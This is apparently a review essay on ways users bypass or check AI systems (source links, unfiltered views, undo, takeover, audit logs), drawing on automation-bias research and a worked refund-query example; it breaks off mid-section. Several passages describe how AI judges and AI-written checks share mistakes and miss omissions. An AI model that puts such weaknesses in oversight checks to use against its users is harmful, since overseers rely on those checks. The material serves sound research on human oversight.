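# Ways around an AI system: do overrides and fallback channels give users real control?

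## What is a fallback channel, and what would make the control it gives meaningful?

Many everyday programs now place an artificial intelligence (AI) model between people and the things they want to read or do. Search engines show an answer above the links, social media feeds rank posts, diagnostic software marks up scans, and assistants send messages on someone's behalf. Most of these programs also offer a way around the model, such as a link to the source, an unranked view, an off switch or a button to reach a human. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have all asked how much control these routes give users, mostly in different terms.

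Suppose a mail program sorts forty new messages by importance and prints a four-line summary at the top, with the original messages one click away. The *AI layer* is the model and the software around it, which stand between the user and the messages. The messages are the *underlying data*, the records from which the AI layer produced its output. Clicking through to a message uses a *fallback channel*, which is any route by which a user reaches data, an action or a responsible person without depending on the AI layer. If the user opens the message to check the summary, that is *verification*, which means checking an AI output against something other than that output. If the user then drags a message out of the low-priority folder where the AI layer put it, that is an *override*, which replaces or reverses what the AI layer decided or did. The *default* is the setting that applies when the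 user does nothing.

People bypass an AI layer for different purposes, and a route that serves one purpose may be useless for another. The simplest purpose is to check an output. For example, a user sees the summary "meeting moved to Thursday", opens the original message, and finds that the meeting was moved to Tuesday. This requires only a link to the message under the summary.

It is harder to see what the AI layer filtered out. The summary links only to the messages it includes, so a note from the landlord that the model ranked thirty-eighth has no link. To find such a note, the user needs the full list of messages in order of arrival and a reason to look through it.

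The user can also act without the AI. With email this seems easy, since she can write the reply herself. It is harder when the AI layer is an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. If she steps in after the agent has sent six of ten replies, she has to manage a *takeover*, which means taking direct control while a task is under way. She needs to know which six replies were sent.

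### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models, in process plants and cockpits where a person was there to take over if the automatic controls failed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who automates a plant because operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer could not automate. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

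To take over a process, an operator needs practice and up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while someone out of practice overshoots, sets it oscillating, and then cannot tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the oscillation. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information, when something unusual has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

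Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator is also expected to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the owners installed the computer to make those decisions better than the operator does.

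Of these problems, the loss of a current picture carries over to an inbox. Oscillation does not, and the user can usually take ten minutes to act. But someone who has read only summaries for a month can open any message in a long thread and still not see what is odd about it. Human-factors researchers call such a person "out of the loop". In an early experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people took longer to make decisions when they had to go back to working without an automated planning aid. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that the loss was greatest for those whose aid had done the most for them.

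### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it. It differs from being out of the loop because it can affect people who have the evidence in front of them. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two resulting errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite what their other instruments show. Checking the aid's prompts should catch commission errors, but people can catch omissions only if they also have a view that the aid has not filtered.

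Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task with a joystick and gauges. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. On six events the monitor gave no prompt, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students working without it. On six others it gave a prompt that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those prompts. They did this even though they underestimated the accuracy of the monitor's directives, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. The participants were students working for course credit, so the rates may not apply to pilots. But mild distrust alone protected these students very little, and that probably holds for other users too.

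Manzey and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to make people check. Their participants, engineering students, ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid displayed a diagnosis, and participants could click to see the raw tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. The experimenters had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid displayed a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 people who had an aid followed it. The readings were enough to diagnose the fault correctly, since 13 of the 14 people working without an aid did so.

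Surprisingly, 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed. People who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while people who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had on ordinary faults. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In a second experiment, they stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked participants what they had looked at. The results suggest three ways of going wrong: skipping part of the check, looking without taking anything in, and noticing the contradiction but siding with the aid anyway. So a person can use an available, accurate fallback channel and still accept the AI layer's wrong conclusion.

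### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. The most fully developed philosophical account is in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone whose task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but controls nothing of importance. They set two conditions for meaningful control, both adapted from theories of when a person is responsible for an action.

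*Tracking* requires that the system respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently, and in the right way, if the reasons or the facts had been different. Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. A mail sorter that ranks messages by the word "urgent" has the same flaw, because it would miss an urgent message from a landlord who worded it politely.

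*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one is in control, even though no one means any harm. An inbox can have this gap too, if the engineers know how often the summariser drops a message but the user, who will have to explain the missed one to her boss, does not.

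The account is awkward to apply to fallback channels because it leaves open whose reasons the system must track. They may be those of designers or lawmakers. That makes sense for a driverless car, which should follow traffic rules whatever its passenger thinks of them, but it also means that a social media feed could be under meaningful *human* control while the person using it has none. The account still explains what fallback channels are for. They let the user's own reasons count where the AI layer has stopped responding to them, and channels that lead to a responsible person also give the user someone who can answer for the result.

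### Four conditions on the person

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. This rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an action that the overseer's workplace ignores by default. An unattractive option, like halting a whole production line, is still a real one. *Epistemic access* is having the information needed to tell whether the system is wrong, and being able to understand it. The overseer also has to know which remedies exist and what they would do, though her knowledge can have gaps if it is enough for the purpose.

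*Self-control* means that she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take it away. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive, the oversight fails however good the controls are. *Fitting intentions* means that she wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who has ample power and knowledge but overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

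All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. They also depend on factors that have little to do with the software. If an employer requires a written report after every override, the overseer may become more careful, or she may stop overriding. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and adds that an overseer who is threatened loses self-control, because someone else is then controlling her actions. According to Sterz and colleagues, automation bias weakens every condition except causal power, which is consistent with the eleven people who opened all the right readings but learned nothing from them.

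Sterz and colleagues wrote about people whose role is to reduce risk to others. An ordinary user mostly has her own interests at stake, so for her, having fitting intentions only means wanting to get the matter right rather than just empty her inbox.

### Independence and persistence

Someone who goes around a system also needs the route itself to have two properties. One is *independence*, the degree to which a fallback channel avoids the model, filters and data choices that may have caused the error. Bainbridge saw the need for it in control rooms, where operators who have learned to work from computer-generated displays are in trouble if they lose those displays in an emergency. She therefore endorsed a proposal to hardwire the displays for the main process information and keep software displays for the detail. She also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for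 it until the trend is beyond control.

In the inbox, asking the assistant "are you sure?" is a check with very little independence, because the same model produces the answer. Opening the message is a much more independent check. Independence could be treated as part of epistemic access, since a check that repeats the original error yields no knowledge, but it deserves its own name because the user cannot tell a dependent check from an independent one. When a dependent check agrees with the summary, she becomes more confident for no good reason.

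*Persistence* is whether a user's choice stays in force and its effects last. A person can have full causal power today and find next week that their choice no longer has any effect. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process, from a reconfiguration, which changes the system lastingly, and from an intervention, which changes its behaviour for a while before the automation resumes. For example, a driver intervenes by pausing automatic parking until a group of preschoolers has walked past. Herrmann counts the automatic resumption as an advantage, because nobody can forget to switch the system back. A choice should therefore last as long as the user meant it to, which is not always as long as possible. A user who turns summaries off usually means them to stay off after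 the next update.

That gives six conditions against which to measure any way around an AI layer. The inbox does unevenly on them.

| Condition | The inbox, with the originals one click away |
| --- | --- |
| Causal power | High: she can open, answer or move any message. Lower once an agent has sent replies. |
| Epistemic access | High for a summary line she doubts, low for a message she does not know exists. |
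| Self-control | Poor with forty messages and five minutes before a meeting. |
| Fitting intentions | Usually present, unless all she wants is an empty inbox. |
| Independence | High for an original message. Lower for the full list, which still sits behind the spam filter. |
| Persistence | A message she moves stays moved. The next one from the same sender may land in low priority again. |

Sterz and colleagues require all of their conditions at once, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. The same applies to the two additions. The original messages give her good control over a wrong summary line but almost none over the landlord's note. Although the note is in the same list, nothing prompts her to look.

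### Exits that nobody uses

These conditions may seem too demanding. A manager with a good secretary does not open her own mail, and nobody thinks she has lost control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can be in control of something without controlling it directly from close by in space and time. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin, knowing that the result is random, is still responsible for the outcome. On this view, a user exercises control when she decides to let the AI layer sort her mail, and how often she opens the originals hardly matters.

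Herrmann gives practical arguments for the same side. He writes that if users had to monitor an AI system in detail and correct it repeatedly, it would be better to replace or reconfigure it. He adds that permanent suspicion creates work and makes the joint result worse. A figure from Skitka supports this. Students with the monitor relied on it too readily and followed bad prompts, but they still responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

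On this view, an exit can matter even if nobody uses it, because it keeps the delegation a choice. Bainbridge noticed something similar among plant operators. Skilled operators know they can take over if required. Without that knowledge, she wrote, the job is one of the worst there is, both very boring and very responsible.

The argument seems right, but it depends on more than the existence of an exit. The user has to understand what she is delegating. Someone who tosses a coin knows exactly what a coin does, whereas a user who hands her mail to a summariser without knowing how often it drops a message has made a much less informed choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a version of this point when they say that a pilot ought to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he may have to do, and that designers must not make checking unduly difficult. The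 exit also has to work. A stop button that nobody has pressed for years looks the same whether or not it is still connected, and Bainbridge's operator was justified in his confidence only while he kept his skill.

This makes low use hard to interpret. If almost nobody opens the original messages, users may have checked the summaries against the originals for a week, found them reliable and stopped, in which case they have a fair claim to be in control of their mail. But the click count would be just as low if they had never noticed the link.

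## How do products let users get past the AI?

The link to an original message is one of the simplest ways around an AI layer. Products offer several others, but nearly all still depend on some part of that layer. Suppose a manager asks a data assistant how much her company refunded last quarter. The assistant uses a language model to write a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases, runs it on the company's table of orders, and answers "$50,000". The company actually refunded $56,000. The query added up orders marked "refunded" but left out those marked "partially refunded", and the manager doesn't know that anything is missing.

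### Getting to the data

If the answer comes with a *source link*, the manager can click on the figure to open the records behind it. She no longer has to rely on the model's wording or arithmetic, but she still relies on the model to choose the right records and on the link to lead to them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines numbers in AI-written research papers, advises organisations to ask which run of an experiment produced a number, not just whether the number appears somewhere. A genuine number can belong to a different experiment or, in the manager's case, a different quarter.

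*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of systems that answer questions from tables, states that users must be able to confirm that the system understood the question, picked the right tables and calculated soundly. The records behind a link help users check the tables and the calculation, but are much less helpful for checking whether the system interpreted "refunded" as the manager meant it.

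An *unfiltered view* shows what the AI would otherwise have ranked, hidden or rewritten. Examples include a chronological feed and the "show original" button under a machine translation. For the manager, it would be the whole table of orders. She would no longer depend on the model's selection, but she would still be affected by anything that happened to the data earlier. The table includes the partial refunds, but as with the landlord's note in the inbox, nothing prompts her to look for them. A spam folder makes omissions easier to find because it holds only what the filter removed. A data assistant could do something similar by printing "150 partially refunded orders not counted" under the total.

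*Direct editing* lets the user change either the output or the instructions that produced it. If the manager corrects the figure on a slide, she fixes only that slide, while adding the missing status to the query fixes the total and everything that other people calculate from it. *HiPaper* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to literature searches by letting the user accept or refuse each extra search term the AI proposes.

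How far a user's edit bypasses the model depends on what the software does with it. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, tested a commercial data assistant that ran the user's edited query exactly as written. Users could also request changes in a chat box, but the model then rewrote the query and could misunderstand them again.

### Changing what happens

With *undo*, the user can return the software to an earlier state if it has saved a copy of that state, called a *checkpoint*. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes an undo mechanism, an on/off switch, and a step where an expert can approve or override a decision before it takes effect. Undo depends on ordinary record-keeping and very little on the model. It only reverses effects inside the system. If the manager has already emailed the figure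 to the board, undo will restore her dashboard but won't correct the number the board received.

*A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype data assistant with checkpoints and approvals. The model can only propose actions, and conventional software with fixed rules decides whether to carry them out. A user's approval covers only the exact query, so a different date range needs a new approval. The prototype behaved as specified in all ten faults that Wu and colleagues staged, but they did not test it with users. It would not have helped the manager, because exact approval guarantees only that the query she approved is the one that runs, and she would have approved this one.

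*Stop and takeover* includes both switching off a feature and taking over the controls. The design studio Projects by IF lists both under one pattern. Its examples are Pinterest, where users can turn off AI recommendations, and the London Underground, where drivers can take manual control when the automatic system fails. The driver is under more time pressure because the train is moving. Projects by IF notes that the takeover itself can create risk, and that users may have to retrace the system's steps to a point before the failure.

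Once the AI is switched off, performance depends on the quality of the non-AI components, which CSIRO lists as a drawback. If the company has kept its old reporting tool, the manager can stop the assistant and run last year's refund report. Without that tool, she has no way to get the number after switching the assistant off unless she can write SQL.

Stopping an AI can also be temporary. Herrmann recommends a pause that ends by itself, which would suit truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in trigger unwanted braking. He also ranks interventions on six levels by how much planning they demand of the user. In the manager's case, rejecting the $50,000 would be level one, replacing it with the right figure level two, changing the rule for this query level three, and changing it for future queries level five. Level four covers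 experiments, and level six covers changes that affect several linked processes. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions. He has not tested them, and he knows of no product that offers all six.

Either the user or the system can start a *hand-off to a person*. Microsoft's design guidance describes a fallback that the system starts when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The system may switch to an older technology or a simpler version of the model, or it may hand control to the user or to support staff. Microsoft warns of hand-offs that come too late or leave people unsure how to take over and what to do next. A more basic problem is that the system starts this fallback only when it registers uncertainty. The refund query would not have triggered it, because the query ran without an error and produced a tidy number.

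The manager therefore needs to be able to start a hand-off to a person herself, for example through the channel for questions and complaints in CSIRO's pattern. How much this helps depends largely on where that person looks, because a support agent who opens the same dashboard will read the same $50,000 figure back to her.

Finally, an *emergency bypass* lets someone go ahead despite the AI layer's decision, as long as the system records it. Suppose the assistant has frozen a supplier's payment as suspicious and the manager releases it anyway, giving a reason. She no longer depends on the model's judgment, only on the access rules and the log. Herrmann wants such records so that colleagues can review interventions later and outsiders can confirm them. For example, if a homeowner overrides a smart alarm, the security service should be able to verify that the homeowner did it.

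The designer has to decide what happens when the audit log fails. Wu and colleagues' prototype stops everything when the approval system fails, but not when the audit log fails. That seems the right choice for an emergency route, which should still work when the logging server is down, but it means some bypasses will go unrecorded.

### Four ways to check one number

Suppose the manager has a vague feeling that $50,000 is low. The company made 400 full refunds and 150 partial ones last quarter, and she could look at four things.

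| Check | What she sees | Does it reveal the missing $6,000? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's explanation | "I added up all refunds from July 1 to September 30." | No. |
| The displayed query | A condition that limits the total to orders with the status "refunded". | Only if she can read it and knows that partial refunds have a status of their own. |
| The rows the query returned | 400 real refunds that add up to $50,000. | No. |
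| The finance team's ledger, which they build from bank payments | 550 payments to customers that add up to $56,000. | Yes, as a difference that somebody still has to explain. |

The explanation is the weakest check because it comes from the same model that misread the question. Making it more accurate would help only a little. "I added up all orders with the status 'refunded'" accurately describes the query, but most managers would accept it without noticing the mistake.

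The query is better evidence because it is what actually ran. But it doesn't contain the words "partially refunded", so the manager has to already know about partial refunds.

The returned rows are the most misleading of the four, because checking them feels so thorough. She could compare all 400 with a bank statement and every one would pass. The query can return a row that isn't a refund the company really made (an error of commission) or leave out a refund that is (an error of omission). Each row she inspects raises her chance of finding an error of commission, but she can't find an omission however many she inspects, because the missing refunds aren't among the returned rows. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) makes the same point about AI-written narratives, which can describe their records accurately even when those records already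 exclude relevant items.

The rows are the right place to look for errors of commission, where a query includes records it shouldn't. One of the questions in Ipeirotis and Zheng's test was how many authors in a book database have the first name Adam. Four of the ten people using the assistant submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams, and got 39 instead of 21. The total doesn't look wrong, but anyone who opened the list behind it would have seen Douglas Adams included.

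The ledger works as a check because it doesn't pass through the model, the query or the status codes. It shows that $6,000 is missing but not why. To find out, someone has to match payments to rows, find the 150 payments left over, and notice that they are all partial refunds. Counting the orders in the table by status would also have worked here, with less effort. That check avoids the query's filter but still uses the same table, so it would fail if the partial refunds had never reached the table. Because a check can avoid one source of error and still be exposed to another, the user has to find out which steps it shares with the answer to judge whether it is any good.

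### Checks that share a mistake

The ledger would also have failed as a check if the finance team had built it from the order table using the same status code, because its figures would have matched the assistant's to the dollar.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) reports a similar failure in a safeguard that calculated published counts from a satellite catalogue in two ways and compared the results. The two calculations used different programming languages and data structures. They agreed on seven counts, of which three were wrong, one by a factor of more than four. Both calculations had imported the same list of definitions, which misread the status codes in the source catalogue. The paper recommends listing every definition that two checks share and comparing each with the original source. That was not quite enough in this case, because the researchers still misread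 two codes when they returned to the documentation to correct the error.

A shared cause can make it much more likely that an assistant and the check on its work are wrong together. If the assistant's total and the check are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred, and even then they will rarely give the same wrong number. If half of each one's errors come from a definition they share, both will be wrong slightly more than one time in twenty, and in nearly all of those cases they will agree. The manager sees agreement in either case. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that someone who sees only the reports cannot tell independent confirmation from several copies of one source.

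Engineers call this *common-mode failure*, and it is a particular problem when AI checks AI. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how a coding agent that misunderstands its instructions will build the same mistake into both its program and its tests, so the program passes. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the first one's interpretation, for instance by reading its code. Even with separate contexts, two copies of one model have the same training data and may tend to misread the instructions in the same way.

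The usual institutional safeguards do not ensure that a system's builder and checker make different mistakes. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for software verification, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence between the people who build a system and those who check it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two companies can meet all three requirements while licensing the same model, which gives them the same blind spots. It argues that engineers should measure how often a particular builder and checker fail together, because they cannot work this out from the organisation chart.

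Some products now have the AI do the checking for convenience. In *MUSE* (2026), a tool for overseeing AI data analysis, the user highlights a result and chooses "Help me verify". The system proposes some plans for checking it, then writes and runs the scripts for the one the user picks. This saves a lot of work and probably catches many mistakes. But the AI decides which checks to offer, and a script that recalculates the refunds with the same condition will get $50,000 again. A useful plan would have to start from the finance ledger, or at least from the full list of statuses.

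### Omissions are harder to catch

Omissions are hard to catch even for a reviewer who knows to look for them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and asked language models to review them. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. The ratio is that high partly because they rarely caught omissions at all. After subtracting the false alarms they raised on correct keys, their detection rate was 30 percentage points for extra answers and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be chance. Chen and colleagues explain that a reviewer can see an extra answer on the page and challenge it, but has to think of a missing one, which is the same job as writing the key.

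The reviewers in that experiment were models given a single set of review instructions, but AI judges of medical notes have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the best available method catches just over a third of the notes with an omission when false alarms are kept to a usable level. The explanation isn't specific to language models, so people probably have the same trouble. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who assessed AI answers about scientific papers worried that readers would not know the AI had ignored an important section unless they had read the paper closely themselves, in which case they would hardly need the answer.

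### How people check AI data analysis

In the first detailed study of this, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professional analysts decide whether answers from ChatGPT's data-analysis feature were right. The analysts could open the AI's explanation and code, the original data, and the tables from each intermediate step. They began 41 of 52 checks by looking at what the AI had done, and tended to turn to the data once something looked odd.

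That order suits errors that are visible in the procedure, but it is less suited to omissions. One question asked for the top five Nivea products, and the AI left out the separate brand "Nivea Men". One analyst discovered this in the original product table, which still listed the brand. Another task asked how many items bought in November had been returned, and the AI counted units when it should have counted distinct products. An analyst checked the original data by hand, but had already used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and accepted the wrong count.

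People without technical training often get only the explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of eight AI analyses, each with at least one flaw. The researchers had checked that the accounts were faithful to the analyses. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most. No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten people missed some of the serious ones. They were better at spotting faulty logic than at noticing omissions. Most did not object to an analysis of sales peaks that ignored holidays, although holidays are a familiar consideration in marketing.

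Virk and Liu then tried to improve the explanations for a second group of 18. Breaking the text into clear steps helped people catch one fairly plain error, in which the AI tested only one price instead of the required range. Eight of nine people caught it, compared with five of ten who read the original version. When the explanation also listed alternative methods beside each step, only four of nine caught it. These groups are tiny, but it seems that more information can make the relevant part harder to notice.

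Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited 20 people who knew SQL and gave them 12 questions each. Half wrote their own queries, and half used an assistant running on GPT-4o that always displayed its SQL, so they could read the query. The assistant cut the time per question by 31%, but its users got 46% of answers right, against 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few people, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and part of it arose because the assistant kept timing out for one participant. Of the 65 wrong answers in the assistant group, 34 came from queries that ran without errors and returned plausible results. Such mistakes were also common without AI, accounting for 26 of the 43 wrong answers in the other group.

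Better displays may help, though results are mixed. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment by Ning and colleagues in which three interfaces built to help people repair AI-written queries did no better than letting them edit the SQL. A later system, SQLucid, highlights how parts of a question correspond to parts of the query. Its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two older tools.

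The models in these studies are now old. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people difficult broken queries to repair, mostly with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. With the AI, they finished 32 of 43 tasks, 23 of those 32 correctly. Without it, they finished 5 of 16. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes per task understanding the query and 1.3 minutes checking the repair. Thirteen people ran their repaired query to see whether the output looked right, a test that the refund query would have passed. Only three compared individual rows with the requirements.

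Some participants deliberately limited what the AI saw. One experienced user withheld the task requirements because they might "influence how it interprets the query", in effect seeking an independent opinion. This may lead to worse repairs. When Sullivan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same broken queries without human involvement, it repaired 90 to 100% of them correctly, a higher rate than the participants achieved with its help. The comparison is rough because the participants worked under time pressure and often gave the model only part of the problem, but people who check a strong model's work can also make it worse.

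Those tasks came with written requirements, though, and the manager did not specify whether a partial refund counts as a refund. A strong model might well notice the second status code and ask her. If it does not, it will write correct SQL that answers the wrong question, and she will need the ledger to discover the mistake.

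## When is it worth a user's while to check the AI?

Opening the ledger takes time, and most of the assistant's answers will be right. Whether the manager should check it depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how reliable the check is, how much harm a mistake would do and how long the check takes.

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of checking. On average a check saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

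*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a company's bookkeeper uses an AI tool to enter supplier invoices. A wrong entry costs the company $200 on average. Comparing an entry with the original invoice costs $4 of her time and catches 80% of errors. Checking a wrong entry therefore saves an average of 0.8 × $200 = $160, so checking every entry is worthwhile if the tool gets more than 4/160, or 2.5%, of them wrong.

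| Error rate | Cost per invoice, unchecked | Cost per invoice, checked | Cheaper choice | Errors per 1,000 that slip through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $20 | $8 | Check | 20 |
| 5% | $10 | $6 | Check | 10 |
| 2.5% | $5 | $5 | Either | 5 if checked, 25 if not |
| 2% | $4 | $4.80 | Don't check | 20 |

At an error rate of 10%, the bookkeeper should check everything. The tool makes 100 errors per 1,000 invoices, and she catches 80 and misses 20. Each invoice costs the company $8, of which $4 is for the check and $4 is for the errors that remain. If a new version of the tool gets only 2% wrong, she should stop checking. All 20 of its errors then remain, so the company's books are no more accurate than before, but the cost per invoice falls to $4.

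Near the threshold, a tiny improvement in the tool can make the books much less accurate. If the tool's error rate drops from just above 2.5% to just below it, she stops checking, and the number of errors that survive rises from about 5 per 1,000 to about 25. The company's total cost barely changes, but the extra errors could leave suppliers waiting for a correct payment.

The rule assumes that correcting a caught error is free and that the user checks an output either fully or not at all. It also leaves out the option of doing the task without the AI. If the bookkeeper could enter an invoice herself for less than $8, including the cost of her own mistakes, she would have no reason to use the 10% tool.

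In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and 51% said they do so selectively. One participant said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they didn't know enough to judge the answer, or when it seemed illogical. These are self-reports, so they don't show how often people actually open the sources.

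### Making the check cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people that tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefits. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The researchers measured *overreliance*, or how often people accept a wrong suggestion.

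In small mazes the highlighted route made no difference, presumably because solving the maze was about as easy as tracing the route. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too, but found no clear one. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. One group of 15 people saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit.

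Higher pay also reduced overreliance on the AI in another of the experiments, where 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to see an explanation. They gave up more for the highlighted route than for written directions, and more for the highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones.

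These results all fit the direction of the rule, but they don't test the threshold. Vasconcelos and colleagues recorded which exits people accepted, not whether they had traced the route, so a lower *c* and a higher *d* look the same in their data. The explanations were also unusually good, because the error was visible in every wrong one.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that whether it faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer is largely irrelevant. They compare mazes to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. By contrast, an AI predicting whether a defendant will reoffend can list the factors that weighed most, but nobody can check the prediction from that list.

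Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and three showed a gain that also appeared when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, so a new test would probably show a less clear pattern. Even a good explanation may let a user confirm that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, its argument fails, but there may still be a legal route to the same exit.

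Software can do some of the checking. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how hard it is to verify AI-written misinformation, an AI agent spent about 18 cents on searching and reading to fact-check an article that had cost 1.4 cents to generate. The check cost about 13 times as much as the article, but the user should compare the 18 cents with the loss from a mistake. If a check on an invoice cost 18 cents and still caught 80% of errors, the bookkeeper's threshold would fall from 2.5% to about 0.1%. The 80% figure is doubtful, though, because an automated checker may share the tool's mistakes.

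### Misjudging the error rate

The bookkeeper has to guess *p*. If she believes it is 2% when it is 5%, she stops checking, and each invoice costs the company $10 instead of $6. The opposite mistake is much cheaper. If she believes it is 5% when it is 2%, she keeps checking, and each invoice costs $4.80 instead of $4.

Because of this asymmetry, a better tool can do harm. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but she believes from the publicity that it is 2%. She stops checking, the cost per invoice rises from $8 to $10, and 50 errors per 1,000 slip through instead of 20. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, derive a more general result from a mathematical model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. When workers overestimate the AI, they withdraw effort too fast, and over some range a more capable AI lowers joint performance. When they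 underestimate it, improvements still help, but more slowly.

The mistake can also last, because someone who has stopped checking sees few errors. Qi and Wang cite an analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. Checking a random sample would help. In 200 invoices, the bookkeeper should catch about eight errors if the error rate is 5% and about three if it is 2%. If the rate is 2%, checking the sample costs the company only $160 more than not checking.

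*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out that people can sensibly copy an assistant they have always found to be right, and that they check more after seeing an assistant make a mistake. The extra checking may not last long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the automated tests on two, and contained an error that the tests missed on the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality.

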